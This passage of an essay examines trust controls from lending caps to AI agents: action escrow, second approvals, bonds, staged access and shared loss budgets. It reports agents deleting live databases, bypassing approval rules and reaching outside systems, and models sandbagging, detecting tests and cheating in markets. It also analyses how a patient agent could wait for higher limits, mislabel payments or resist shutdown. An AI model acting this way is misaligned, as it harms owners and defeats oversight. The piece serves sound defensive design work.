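A fixed cap makes a lender refuse business, and the lost profit can be large. Suppose a lender with 1,000 customers raises its cap from $10,000 to $20,000, and everyone borrows the full amount. If five of them are cheats, they take an extra $50,000. At a profit of 1% a month, the 995 honest customers bring in an extra $99,500 every month. On these figures, the higher cap pays for itself within a month, and the same argument would support raising it again. The lender still needs a cap because the figures could be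 wrong. If there were 100 cheats, for example, their thefts could bankrupt it, so it should base the cap on how much it can afford to lose.

A truster can reduce the cost of a cap by applying it only to the unprotected part of the trade. Once a seller's prepaid orders reach the cap, he can still accept more orders through escrow.

The people who earn money from a client should not be able to waive the cap, because each exception can look profitable to them. Credit Suisse earned $16 million from Archegos in 2020 and expected $40 million in 2021. If a default could lose the bank $5.5 billion, earning $40 million a year looks profitable to anyone who puts the chance of default below 0.7% a year. An employee whose bonus depends on that revenue may accept much worse odds, since he won't have to repay the loss.

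Risk staff need the power to refuse a trade, and protection from managers who want them to approve it. After the default, Credit Suisse began capping the face value of clients' positions and set strict deadlines for correcting breaches. It also planned to report larger breaches of potential exposure limits to its executive board if they lasted more than five days. FINMA ordered UBS, which had taken over Credit Suisse, to apply its limits on positions relating to individual clients throughout the group, and to consider employees' risk-taking when setting their bonuses. Under the Basel standard, a bank that exceeds the 25% limit must tell its supervisor immediately, so its managers can't approve an exception without the supervisor knowing.

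Someone still has to be able to change a cap as the business grows. A bank's board could review it once a year for all clients together, when no particular client is asking for more. Market movements can push a client over the cap without any new trades, and selling everything immediately might make the loss worse. The bank can allow time to reduce the position, but it should refuse any trade that adds to it in the meantime.

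## Escrow, second approval and forfeitable stakes for AI agents

A company can hold an AI agent's changes to its customer database until a person or a program approves them for the live database. This is escrow applied to the agent's work instead of to money. An agent that tries to wreck the database gains nothing if the check rejects its change, however good the agent's record is.

### Holding an action until someone has checked it

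The hold protects the company only against faults that the check can find. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that programs can test software and errors in it surface quickly, while legal work needs a qualified practitioner's assessment. A company might therefore hold code for ten minutes and a contract for several days. Tests catch mistakes more easily than sabotage, because an agent that can read the tests can write a harmful change that passes them.

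Checking every action an agent takes soon becomes too expensive. If an agent makes 300 changes a day and a person needs ten minutes to check each one, the company has to pay for 50 hours of checking a day. It needs a way to decide which actions can go ahead without waiting for a check.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) sorts actions by how well the owner could recover from them. Reversible actions, such as editing a file when the system keeps earlier versions, need only a reliable way to undo them. Compensable actions, such as deleting too many records when a recent backup exists, can cause a loss that the parties can measure and cap in advance. Actions that leak private data, make irreversible payments or cause physical damage need approval beforehand, because neither repair nor a capped payment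 is enough.

The same command can belong in different groups. An agent at Replit, a coding company, deleted a live database while nobody was supposed to change the code. A deletion like this might set work back by a few hours if there is a good backup, but it should wait for approval if there isn't one.

Holding the final output doesn't prevent damage the agent does earlier. An agent that analyzes a hospital's 50,000 medical records has to read them first, and if it can also send email, it can leak them while its report waits for approval. Like the customer who gives a jeweler her diamond, the hospital has to hand over something valuable before the work can be done. To prevent a leak, the hospital would have to hold the agent's outgoing messages too, or run the agent on a computer with no outside connection.

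### Fees and funds in the Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of payment rules called the Agentic Risk Standard. The rules distinguish jobs that put only the agent's fee at risk from jobs that require the customer to hand over other money as well. A customer who orders a slide deck risks only the fee, which stays in escrow until she has the slides. If she asks an agent to trade currency, it needs her money before anyone can check the result. The fee still goes into escrow, and an insurer can also cover the money she hands over. The insurer may ask the agent's provider for collateral, which works as a performance bond.

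In an example from Hua and colleagues, Andy wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars, and his AI assistant hires another AI agent to do it. The assistant offers a fee of $0.50, the other agent asks for $2, and they sign an agreement at $2. The assistant puts the fee into escrow. An insurer offers to cover the $10 for a premium of $0.20 if the hired agent locks up $1 as collateral. Andy pays the premium, the agent posts the $1, and the payment system releases the $10.

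The agent then makes the exchange through a bank and submits the receipt. If an evaluator accepts it, the agent receives its $2 fee and gets its $1 back. If the agent has sent the money somewhere else, Andy gets the fee back, the agent can lose its $1, and the insurer repays Andy up to the policy limit. If the agent had refused to post collateral, Andy could still have gone ahead by signing a statement that he accepted the whole risk.

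These terms protect Andy but do little to deter the agent. It would gain $9 by stealing the $10 and forfeiting its $1 collateral, compared with $2 for doing the job. Ignoring the agent's future business, the collateral would have to exceed $8 to make stealing less profitable than doing the job. The insurer would lose $9 on each theft, so a $0.20 premium covers its losses only if fewer than about one job in 45 ends in theft.

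Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs in which customers had to hand over money first. The median job involved about $55, and agents failed 15% of the time on average. Customers estimated the risk from a sample of past jobs and bought insurance if it seemed worth the premium. The more collateral the insurer asked for, the less likely providers were to post it. When a provider refused, half the customers went ahead uninsured and the rest canceled.

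When the premium equaled the insurer's expected loss, customers chose insurance for 45% of jobs. Their losses fell by 61%, but the insurer finished $1,412 in debt. Insurers usually add a markup, called a loading, to the premium. With a 10% loading, the insurer finished with $3,419. At the highest loading, which doubled the premium, customers chose insurance for 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%.

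The debt was probably bad luck, because premiums equal to expected losses should let the insurer break even on average. But a real insurer without a markup or reserves would not survive an unlucky year. The 61% also leaves out the premiums customers paid. Without a markup, those premiums would on average equal what the insurer paid out beyond the collateral, so customers as a group gained only from the collateral and from canceling risky jobs. Insurance did also spare individual customers from large losses.

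The simulation is a poor guide to cash-in defection because its failures were random. An agent was as likely to fail on a $50 job as on a $5,000 one, and in these runs the insurer knew each agent's exact failure rate. An agent that plans to cash in might instead complete 99 jobs of $50 and then steal $5,000 on the next. Given the clean record, an insurer that cautiously assumed a 1% risk would charge a $50 premium to insure the last job, and would lose the $5,000 minus any collateral.

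Two of the paper's authors work for t54.ai, which publishes the standard's code, and another works for Virtuals ACP, whose protocol handles payments between agents. Both companies stand to gain if customers trust agents with more money. But Hua and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the risk is the hard part, and that an insurer who underestimates it will go bankrupt.

### When a second approval is independent

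The standard also requires two approvals before the system releases Andy's $10, one from his assistant and one from either Andy or the insurer. Unlike in ordinary two-of-three custody, Andy and the insurer can't release the money without the assistant. The insurer has a reason to be careful about approving because it will have to repay Andy if the money disappears.

A second approval, like an extra signature, is most useful when the approver would not make the same mistake as the agent. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its actions wrong. If a reviewer catches 90% of those errors, only 0.1% of actions go wrong. But if the reviewer is a copy of the agent and shares its blind spots on half of the errors, it misses that half and a tenth of the rest, so 0.55% of actions still go wrong. Adding ten more copies could not bring the figure below 0.5%. If the agent is dishonest, a copy may also have the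 same reason to let a theft through.

A human approver doesn't share the model's blind spots but may get too many requests to read. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can become overloaded faster than humans can intervene. Holding only the most dangerous actions for approval would give the approver time to read each request.

The approver also needs evidence the agent can't alter. A manager who approves payments from the agent's own summary is in a similar position to Bybit's signers, who all relied on a falsified web page. Bindschaedler and colleagues handle claims for damage according to who signed the record of what happened. If the database provider signed it, the claim can be paid automatically unless someone challenges it. If only the operator's software signed it, the claim goes to an arbitrator.

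In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested approval inside teams of agents. A manager agent divided each programming job among eight coding agents, and all nine ran on the same Claude model. One job was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Because treatment cost $4,000, it could not do both, and the agents had to choose how many cases to miss.

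The team's program usually caught fewer cases than one written by a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, its catch rate was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but no more than about five with the other two models.

Srinivasan and colleagues then made each coder get a reviewer's approval before finishing. They tried review by separate reviewers, by fellow coders and by the manager. In further versions, they told the reviewers to consider the whole system's safety. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap. Making one coder responsible for the finished program's safety, with authority to change anyone's code, helped more. The most reliable arrangement combined this safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

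Across the models, a single agent's program caught about 24 points more cases than a team's. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, and when they noticed harm, they were more likely to ignore it or leave it to someone else. The gap fell to about four points after adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

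Another Claude model judged from the transcripts whether agents had done these things. It already had access to each program's results, which may have influenced its judgments. The explanation also worked less well on a second job, a news recommender, where the gaps between teams and single agents ranged from 3 to 17 points.

The agents in these experiments were supposed to cooperate and had no reason to steal, and the agents on each team all ran the same model. The results therefore don't show whether a different model would make a better approver, or whether a copy of the same model would help to hide a betrayal. They do give a company good reason to make one approver responsible for the whole result, with the power to test and refuse it, because an approver who sees only one part may assume that somebody else has checked the rest.

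### A stake larger than the gain from cheating

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* tested whether a stake would make AI sellers more honest. Ten sellers and ten buyers traded for ten rounds. All of them ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. High-quality goods cost $4 to make and sold for $8. Low-quality goods cost $2 to make, so a seller could earn $6 by passing them off as high-quality, compared with $4 for an honest sale.

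In some markets, sellers could stake $8 on their description of the goods. A buyer who received a counterfeit could pay $1 to challenge the seller and collect the stake, leaving the seller with a $2 loss on the sale. By the bond-size formula, this stake makes cheating less profitable than honesty if buyers challenge more than a quarter of counterfeits.

Counterfeit sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, or from 13% of all sales to 3%. But sellers didn't have to offer the stake, and buyers bought everything on sale, so a seller who cared only about profit would have sold counterfeits without a stake and lost nothing. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from how GPT-4o responded to the rules, and a model better at maximizing profit might have cheated more.

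The researchers also asked sellers in markets without stakes about their intentions. Each seller had been instructed to pursue profit and nothing else. When asked to imagine that the market was about to close and delete their reputations, all of them chose to switch to low-quality goods. This is weak evidence of how often agents would cheat on their own initiative, because the question was hypothetical and the only other answer was to stay honest, but it suggests that GPT-4o could recognize the exit problem. In answer to another question, 63% of sellers said they would take a new identity to escape bad reviews.

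In further tests, the researchers posted messages about financial trouble where the sellers could read them. The table gives the average number of counterfeit sales per run.

| Message to sellers | Without stakes | With stakes available |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| The platform has raised its fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Competitors have cut their prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| A loan payment is due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

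The stake made little difference after the message about a price war. The paper suggests that stakes work less well when competition squeezes profits. But prices in the simulation were fixed, so the message did not change what a seller could earn by being honest or by cheating. If the message had an effect, it was by changing how GPT-4o responded to the same payoffs.

The researchers ran each version only five times, and the results varied widely between runs, so the price-war result could also be chance. The sellers who received messages could communicate with one another, unlike those in the first row, which may be why they sold far fewer counterfeits even without stakes. Given these limits and the model's age, the experiment is better evidence that stakes can change an AI agent's behavior than of how large a stake today's agents would need.

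### What an AI agent can forfeit

The sellers in that market lost points from a score they were instructed to maximize. Most real agents have no money of their own. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) explains that a person or institution remains the legal principal even when an agent carries out the transaction. If an agent causes a loss, its operator or developer will usually pay.

A fine on the operator deters the agent only if the agent cares about the operator's money or the operator can change what the agent does. The fine can work in the second case even if the agent doesn't care about money. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance each year of causing a $50,000 loss to a customer, and the operator could reduce this to 2% by spending $2,000 on better checks. If the customer bears the loss, the operator saves $2,000 by doing nothing. If the operator has posted a $50,000 bond, the checks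 save it an average of $4,000 a year, so it has a reason to pay for them.

Whoever posts the bond must be able to change what the agent does. A shop that rents an AI model can restrict the agent's permissions or switch to another model, but usually only the model's developer can retrain it. If the shop forfeits its bond, the developer loses nothing unless their contract makes the developer pay or the shop switches to a competitor.

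Bindschaedler and colleagues designed a system in which the operator or a surety posts a bond, separate from the fee, to cover compensable actions. Before each action, the system checks that the bond can cover the action's largest possible payout in addition to all open exposure, much as a surety limits the total of a contractor's unfinished jobs. When something goes wrong, the system first tries to repair the damage, for example by restoring a backup, and the bond pays only for what remains.

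In tests with simulated database failures, the bond reduced the share of uncompensated harm by 49.8 percentage points compared with a system that only checked permissions and attempted repairs. The tests did not examine whether agents or operators became more careful. An ordinary escrow service with the same payout rule did equally well. The blockchain version of the bond mainly prevents the operator or platform from refusing to pay.

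*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a harsher penalty for owners, who could lose the right to deploy new agents as well as their collateral. An owner with 500 profitable agents might take more care to avoid this than a $10,000 fine. But the penalty would do little to a fraudster who planned to use one agent once, unless the authorities could recognize him under another name.

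An operator could also give the agent a budget of its own. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents deposit computing time, which they would lose if they broke a contract, but leaves the details of enforcement to later work. An agent whose goals require many more calculations next month may keep the contract to avoid losing $1,000 of computing time. The deposit would not deter an agent whose only goal is to finish today's task, because it has no use for the budget afterward.

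An agent won't necessarily value a budget just because the account is in its name. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that giving an AI property rights amounts to giving it a reward function, the measure of success it learns to pursue. A developer who can reliably make an agent value money might do better to make it value honest work directly. The stronger case for a budget is that money and computing time are useful for many different goals, so a stake could deter an agent even if its developer has misjudged its goals, as long as those goals extend beyond the current task.

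The operator can also threaten to take away the agent's future work. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation brings it more business and therefore more to steal. As with human sellers, the threat of losing that reputation may not deter the agent if it can easily return under another name. A stake adds to what the agent would lose by stealing, but its cost can also change how much effort the agent puts into quality.

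The threat of shutdown may not deter an agent that doesn't value its own continued operation. Even an agent that does may not mind being shut down if other copies keep pursuing the same goals. If the operator already plans to replace the agent next month, it has at most a month of operation to lose. An agent with more to lose has a reason to behave well, but also to hide its misconduct or resist shutdown.

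Removing an agent's access can prevent further losses even when the threat of removal would not have deterred it. If an operator revokes the agent's password to a bank account, the agent can no longer take money from that account. This works only if the agent hasn't already moved the money or made itself another password.

### The case for letting AI systems own assets

*Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) mentions an earlier proposal to let AI systems hold assets so that courts could fine them as they fine corporations. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues more broadly that AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages if they can outperform humans at most economically valuable work and pursue long-term goals of their own.

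Salib and Goldstein argue that current law makes conflict between humans and AI systems more likely. The law treats an AI system as its developer's property, and the developer will want to switch it off or reprogram it if its goals turn out to be wrong. The AI expects this and has a reason to strike first, and humans who foresee that have a reason to act sooner. Threatening the AI with further punishment does little to deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

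A promise not to switch the AI off would not be enough either. Salib and Goldstein doubt that humans could credibly commit to it as AI systems became more powerful. They also point out that such a promise benefits the AI only by making humans worse off, whereas trade can benefit both sides. For example, humans might provide computing power in return for a new medicine, and each completed exchange would give both sides a reason to keep the next one possible.

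An AI that expects its developer to replace it within a year is in much the same position as the seller who plans to stop trading in six months. It may gain more by stealing now than by continuing to cooperate. Enforceable contracts and secure property could change its choice by making later payments believable, which would raise its continuation value.

The AI must also be patient, and its gain from betrayal must be limited. Salib and Goldstein accept that no contract could stop an AI from destroying or permanently disempowering humanity, because nobody would be left to enforce it. They rely instead on many small contracts to make peace more valuable than conquest.

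Humans also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade can continue even if AI systems become better at every job. Suppose an AI earns $1,000 an hour from research and needs ten minutes to do some bookkeeping. Doing the bookkeeping would cost the AI about $167 in lost research income, so it gains by paying a human $30 to do it. But if the AI could finish in one minute, it would lose only about $17 and would no longer pay $30. Humans would then have to accept less or find something else to offer.

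Property also gives an AI more power to do harm. An agent with $100,000 of its own could lose that money as a penalty, but it could also spend it on computers that its developer doesn't control. A court could seize only the assets it could find. Requiring another party's signature to move the money would be safer, but the AI would have less reason to value money it couldn't freely spend.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues, against some critics, that humans could still switch off a dangerous AI system that had legal rights. It says existing law already balances rights against one another and could allow a shutdown after a fair procedure, with more paperwork than for ordinary property. A slow procedure would be dangerous if the agent could keep acting in the meantime. But *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that people can take an AI system offline temporarily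 without harming it permanently. An operator could therefore pause the agent immediately and hold the hearing later.

Stronger property rights for AI systems would make it harder to use forfeitable stakes with them. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AI systems own their weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and the computing power they need to exist, and that nobody should be able to take these away. This would protect an AI from arbitrary deletion, but it would also mean that no penalty could take what may be its most valuable possessions. Its other assets could still serve as a stake.

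*Against Coercion* also leaves open how the law should count agents that can copy themselves. Suppose an AI with $10,000 in savings makes a copy that owns nothing, and the copy steals $50,000. If the law treats them as separate agents, the original keeps its $10,000 and the copy has nothing to forfeit. If the law treats them as one agent, the original can lose its savings because of a copy it may no longer control.

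## Rising limits and loss budgets for an AI agent's access

Even an AI agent with nothing to forfeit can do only as much damage as its access allows. Its operator can therefore use *staged access*, giving the agent a little access at first and more as evidence about its conduct accumulates, as a lender does with credit. Several proposals from 2026 take this approach. They differ mainly in what counts as evidence and in whether any amount of it can raise the final limit.

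### What an access limit has to count

A lender can set a credit limit as one sum of money, but an AI agent's operator has to limit several kinds of access, each with its own balance at risk. The limits below are only illustrations.

| Access | Balance at risk | Possible starting limit | Possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | All the payments the agent can make before someone checks them | $1,000 between checks | $10,000 between checks |
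| Data | Every record it can copy, alter or delete | 100 customer records | 5,000 records, with no way to send them outside |
| Credentials | Everything its passwords open, including the power to create more passwords | One test server for one hour | Never an administrator's account |
| Deployment | Every user a faulty release reaches before someone reverses it | 1% of users | 20% of users until a person approves the rest |
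| Irreversible actions | Whatever backups, refunds and repairs can't recover | None without approval | A fixed loss budget |

One kind of access can lead to another. A $1,000 spending limit offers little protection if the agent also has a password that lets it change the limit. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 695 documented incidents, including one in which Amazon's Kiro agent was assigned to fix a bug. Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, so the amount at risk depended on that access, not on the size of the bug. It bypassed the rule that two people must approve production changes and took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

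A limit on data access needs to count all the records an agent has read over time. An agent that may read 100 records a day can read 36,500 in a year, and if it can keep copies, nobody can take them back. An operator can reset a spending limit once someone has checked the earlier payments, but can reset a data limit only if the operator knows that the agent has kept none of the data.

### What raises and lowers the limit

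Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that an agent's freedom should grow with its reputation. Less trusted agents would face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of their transactions, while those with a high reputation would work with minimal intervention. Permissions would also vary with the task. An agent with a good enough reputation could hold standing permission for routine work that is easy to reverse, but in a hospital it would get access only for the duration of one task, with a person's approval where appropriate. An agent that handed part of its job to another agent could pass on only the access that part required.

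Reputation has the same weakness here as on eBay. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They suggest separate credentials for separate skills, and scores for how an agent works as well as for its results. Both would help an operator judge competence, but a patient agent can earn every credential honestly just to get the access that comes with it.

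*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* sets an agent's budget by tests instead of a work record. It sorts actions into five levels, each with a larger budget, from small pre-approved tasks to creating other agents and finally self-modification. Three tests measure how well an agent obeys constraints when its instructions become shorter, whether it resists invented facts, and how it responds to ethical objections. The lowest result sets the level, so an agent that qualifies for level four on two tests and level one on the third gets the level-one budget.

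Test results also lose value with age. Suppose an agent scores 0.90, the score falls by about 5% a week, and its level requires 0.70. The agent drops a level after about five weeks unless it passes a new test. Random audits are more frequent at higher levels, and an agent that fails one loses its level immediately.

The paper proves that an agent's exposure can't exceed its budget, but it counts only the contract penalties the agent would owe as exposure. An agent facing a $500 penalty might still be able to delete a database worth $50,000. Test results may also be misleading, because AI models in experiments cited by Tomašev and colleagues detected that they were being evaluated, or performed worse on purpose. The paper proposes changing the questions regularly, which makes answers harder to memorize but doesn't stop an agent from behaving well whenever it suspects a test.

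*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lets an agent's performance determine its current access but not its maximum access. When a user grants access, she fixes a set of permitted effects, B. If the system later proposes a different set, the agent gets only the effects that are also in B. The system can reduce access freely and expand it when specified evidence supports this, but only a new decision by the user can change B.

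Suppose B covers editing files, running tests and sending code to one named branch of a project. The agent starts with editing and testing. After 50 successful jobs it may also get permission to send code to the branch, but even after 5,000 it can't release anything to customers.

Zhang and Zhang insist on the ceiling because the agent often produces the evidence. An agent that writes both the code and the tests can pass any number of tests. Evidence from an independent evaluator could justify relying on a tighter bound than B, but the agent's own results can't. Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent's effects stay within the ceiling if a monitor the agent can't control checks every protected action and no action does more than the monitor has verified. The proof doesn't help a user choose B, and they have not yet measured how often the system would interrupt useful work.

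Sometimes a limit should fall even though the agent has done nothing wrong. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose evaluation assumed certain market conditions. After a severe disruption, the evaluation results are still genuine but are a poor guide to how the agent will trade. The system could lower the agent's position limits, require a person to approve each trade, or let it only make recommendations. New evidence could restore its access, up to a ceiling its owner has set. Shajari's prototype changed the agent's limits as designed in simulated trading, but this doesn't show how much money such changes would save.

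### When an old record stops applying

An operator can replace the model behind an agent overnight and keep the agent's name, passwords and record, whereas a human seller's ratings are still about the same person even if he becomes greedier or more careless.

Changes to memory and tools can matter as much. Zhang and Zhang describe a coding agent that has permission to find out why a test failed. The agent saves text from an untrusted tool as a rule for later use, replaces its local testing program with one that connects to the network, and hands the next phase to an agent that releases software. If the permission remains in force, a system the user never assessed now holds it. A tool can also keep its name while the remote program behind it changes.

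Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, it would have only a 5% chance of such a record, so the operator can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. If the operator then switches the agent to a new model and it completes 20 tasks without a failure, the operator can be equally confident only that the new rate is below about 14%. The earlier 1,000 tasks are evidence about the new model only to the extent that it behaves like the old one.

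Even if the agent stays the same, its task can change. For example, a thousand good edits to files that only programmers see are weak evidence of how well the agent would judge whether to release software to customers.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* proposes canceling an agent's certification after any change to its weights or architecture. This rule catches a new model but could miss a new memory or tool that leaves the weights unchanged. Canceling permission after every change would catch these too, but an agent with a memory could then lose its permission after every task. Zhang and Zhang propose that the user list the kinds of change that leave a permission in force. For example, a permission might continue after the agent saves a note about file names, but a new payment tool would suspend it before the next protected action.

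If an agent's limit starts at $1,000 and grows by 5% a week, but the operator replaces the model every four weeks and resets the limit each time, the limit will never rise much above $1,200. The operator could instead keep part of the limit after a small update and repeat the most important tests.

### An agent that can wait

Suppose an operator starts an agent's access at $1,000 of possible loss and raises it by a fixed percentage each stage until it reaches $10,000. The agent wants to take as much as it can. It values honest work at nothing, and a dollar at the next stage is worth 99.9 cents to it now. By the waiting rule for credit limits, it waits as long as

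0.999 × (1 + g) > 1,

where g is the growth in the limit per stage. Any growth above about 0.1% is enough, so the agent waits whether the limit rises by 5% or by 25%. To make it act early, the operator would have to raise the limit so slowly that reaching $10,000 took about 2,300 stages, or 44 years if each stage lasted a week.

If there is a 10% chance at each stage that the operator replaces the agent before it can act, a dollar at the next stage is worth 0.9 × 0.999, or about 90 cents. The agent then waits only if the limit grows by more than about 11%.

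| Growth per stage | No chance of replacement | 10% chance of replacement per stage |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Waits 48 stages, then takes $10,000 | Takes $1,000 at once |
| 25% | Waits 11 stages, then takes $10,000 | Waits 10 stages, then takes $9,313 if it is still in place |

In the last case the agent acts one stage before the ceiling, because the final rise, from $9,313 to $10,000, is only 7.4%. The agent has about a 35% chance of lasting that long, so the operator loses about $3,250 on average. The slow rise costs the operator $1,000 and exposes the agent immediately.

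Raising the limit slowly works only if the agent minds being replaced. If it is content for its successor or another copy to take the money, it loses nothing by being replaced and can wait for a higher limit. The operator can't tell whether a clean record at $1,000 comes from an honest agent or one that is waiting to steal more. As with human sellers, a clean record is better evidence that the agent is careful than that it is honest. Running 1,000 copies for a week gives the operator 1,000 weeks of evidence about mistakes, but if one copy is willing to wait, the others probably are too.

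Replacing agents often will expose some bad ones early, but it may also tempt others that would otherwise have stayed honest. Suppose an agent places some value on honest work. If it expects to stay in place indefinitely, it will keep working honestly at the ceiling as long as each stage is worth at least $10 to it. With a 10% chance of replacement, each stage has to be worth about $1,009.

The ceiling works without the operator having to guess what the agent values. If the operator stops raising the limit at $5,000, an agent that is waiting until it can take $10,000 can take only $5,000. But if the operator raises the ceiling for every agent with a clean record, it works the same way as a rising limit.

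### One budget for many agents

A $10,000 ceiling on each agent still lets 100 agents lose $1 million together. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes a *loss budget*, a cap on the total irreversible loss that an agent or a group of agents may expose its owner to. Before each action, a program outside the agents' control estimates how much the owner could lose after refunds and repairs, and reserves that amount from the budget. If the reservation would take the total over the budget, the program instead refuses the action or refers it to someone who can approve an exception. If the action doesn't go ahead, the reserved amount returns to the budget.

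The program checks the budgets of the agent, its project and the whole company in a single step, so two agents can't both reserve the last $10,000.

Mohammadi simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each handled one product line and could order up to $50,000 of goods at a time. The company was willing to risk losing $250,000 in a trading day. Then an alert about rising prices made it sensible for every agent to buy at the same time. The settings imply about 24 ordinary orders a day and about 125 more during the alert.

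With only the separate caps in place, the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, although no agent broke its own limit. The average loss was $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance. Under the same rules, losses from ten agents stayed within the tolerance, but 200 agents lost 9.7 times the tolerance and 1,000 agents lost 48 times, or $12 million. The multiple of 48 is partly due to keeping the tolerance at $250,000 as the number of agents grew. A company with 20 times as many agents might tolerate 20 times the loss, but its losses would still be 2.4 times that amount.

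The shared budget kept losses within the tolerance in every run. It reserved 52% of the price of each order, although the company lost only 25% on average. For orders of $15,000, it reserves $7,800 each, so it runs out after 32 orders. On average, the company would lose a total of $120,000 on those orders, just under half the tolerance. The rest is a margin for orders that turn out worse than average.

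The budget also reduced trade. Ordinary orders typically used about 85% of it, and the agents could place only 14% of the orders they proposed during the alert. Later orders had to wait until the company renewed the budget. Allowing a limited number of approved exceptions restored 93% of the later trade and added $75,000 to the recorded exposure. Doubling the budget let more orders through during the alert, but losses then exceeded the tolerance in up to a third of runs.

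The shared budget also limited theft by agents working together. In another test, the agents tried to move $1.5 million by splitting it into small payments, as human fraudsters do across accounts. The separate caps let all of it through, while the shared budget let through $459,000. Limiting each agent to 5% of the shared budget reduced the amount to $200,000.

The case for a shared budget is strongest if agents tend to act together. Mohammadi looked for this in 38,452 records from two public benchmarks. In one, researchers had hidden malicious instructions in material the agents would read. On average, each instruction led 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same outside action, despite working on different tasks. This doesn't show how often such attacks happen in real companies, but it gives an operator good reason not to treat its agents' losses as independent.

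### Why stopping after a loss is too late

An operator might prefer to let the agents trade freely and halt them all once losses reach $250,000, though halting them doesn't cancel the orders they have already placed. Mohammadi tested a circuit breaker of this kind. With instant information, losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance, because the last orders carried the total past the limit. When the information arrived 50 time steps late, a delay as long as the rush of orders itself, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance, compared with 2.4 times without a breaker.

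AI companies face the same timing problem. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had introduced monitoring tools to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, with an automatic pause if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. An agent that makes a $1,000 payment every minute could spend $30,000 in half an hour.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This can prevent the loss, but only if the program recognizes the action as dangerous. A loss budget doesn't depend on distinguishing an honest payment from a theft, because it counts both against the limit, but it does require an estimate of how much the owner could lose.

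### Losses that are hard to price

In Mohammadi's simulation, charging half the correct amount led to excessive losses in 32% of runs. Charging four times the correct amount let the agents complete only 5% of their proposed purchases by value. An operator will soon notice if orders stop going through, but it may not notice that its charges are too low until the money has gone, so overestimating losses is safer when in doubt.

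Agents could also defeat the budget by passing off final payments as refundable. This let them move $1.0 million, and losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs. The program therefore has to classify each payment itself instead of accepting the agent's description.

Even honest estimates can fail when conditions change. In further runs, the event that triggered the rush of orders also made them harder to undo, so the company recovered only 25% of their value instead of 75%. A $15,000 order then cost the company $11,250 on average, but the program had reserved only $7,800. Losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, while the budget's records showed everything within limits. Adjusting the charges during the rush helped only if it happened almost immediately. With a delay of five time steps out of 50, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39% of runs.

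Many kinds of harm have no market price. A $10,000 budget allows an agent to put 1,000 medical records at risk if the hospital values a leaked record at $10, but only ten if it values one at $1,000. Mohammadi suggests separate budgets for losses that don't share a unit, such as money, data and downtime, but does not test them. The hospital would no longer need to convert records into dollars, but it would still have to decide how many leaked records it could accept. If it can accept none, any action that could leak one needs approval beforehand, no matter how well the agent has performed.

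The owner may also bear only part of the loss, so a company that counts only its own losses will set its budget too high. When Kiro took the cloud system offline, the people who lost service had never used the agent. Wang and colleagues found harm to outsiders in other incidents where agents worked with little supervision.

### Harm that nobody notices

An agent's record includes only the failures that someone has found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It found the fourth, which took place in January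 2026, only in August. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

This account shows how long an agent's record can look cleaner than it is. An operator who raised an agent's limit by 5% for each week without a known incident would have taken it from $1,000 to about $4,300 in the 30 weeks or so before the discovery. Nothing in the account suggests that Claude was building up trust in order to betray it.

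A good record can also make the next failure harder to notice. Wang and colleagues found incidents in which supervision lapsed while the system was still performing as expected. Random audits that become more frequent as access grows would help counter this. The operator should also wait before counting good behavior. If data leaks usually take six months to come to light, the operator should wait six months before counting a month without a known leak toward a higher limit.

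### Access withdrawn after misconduct

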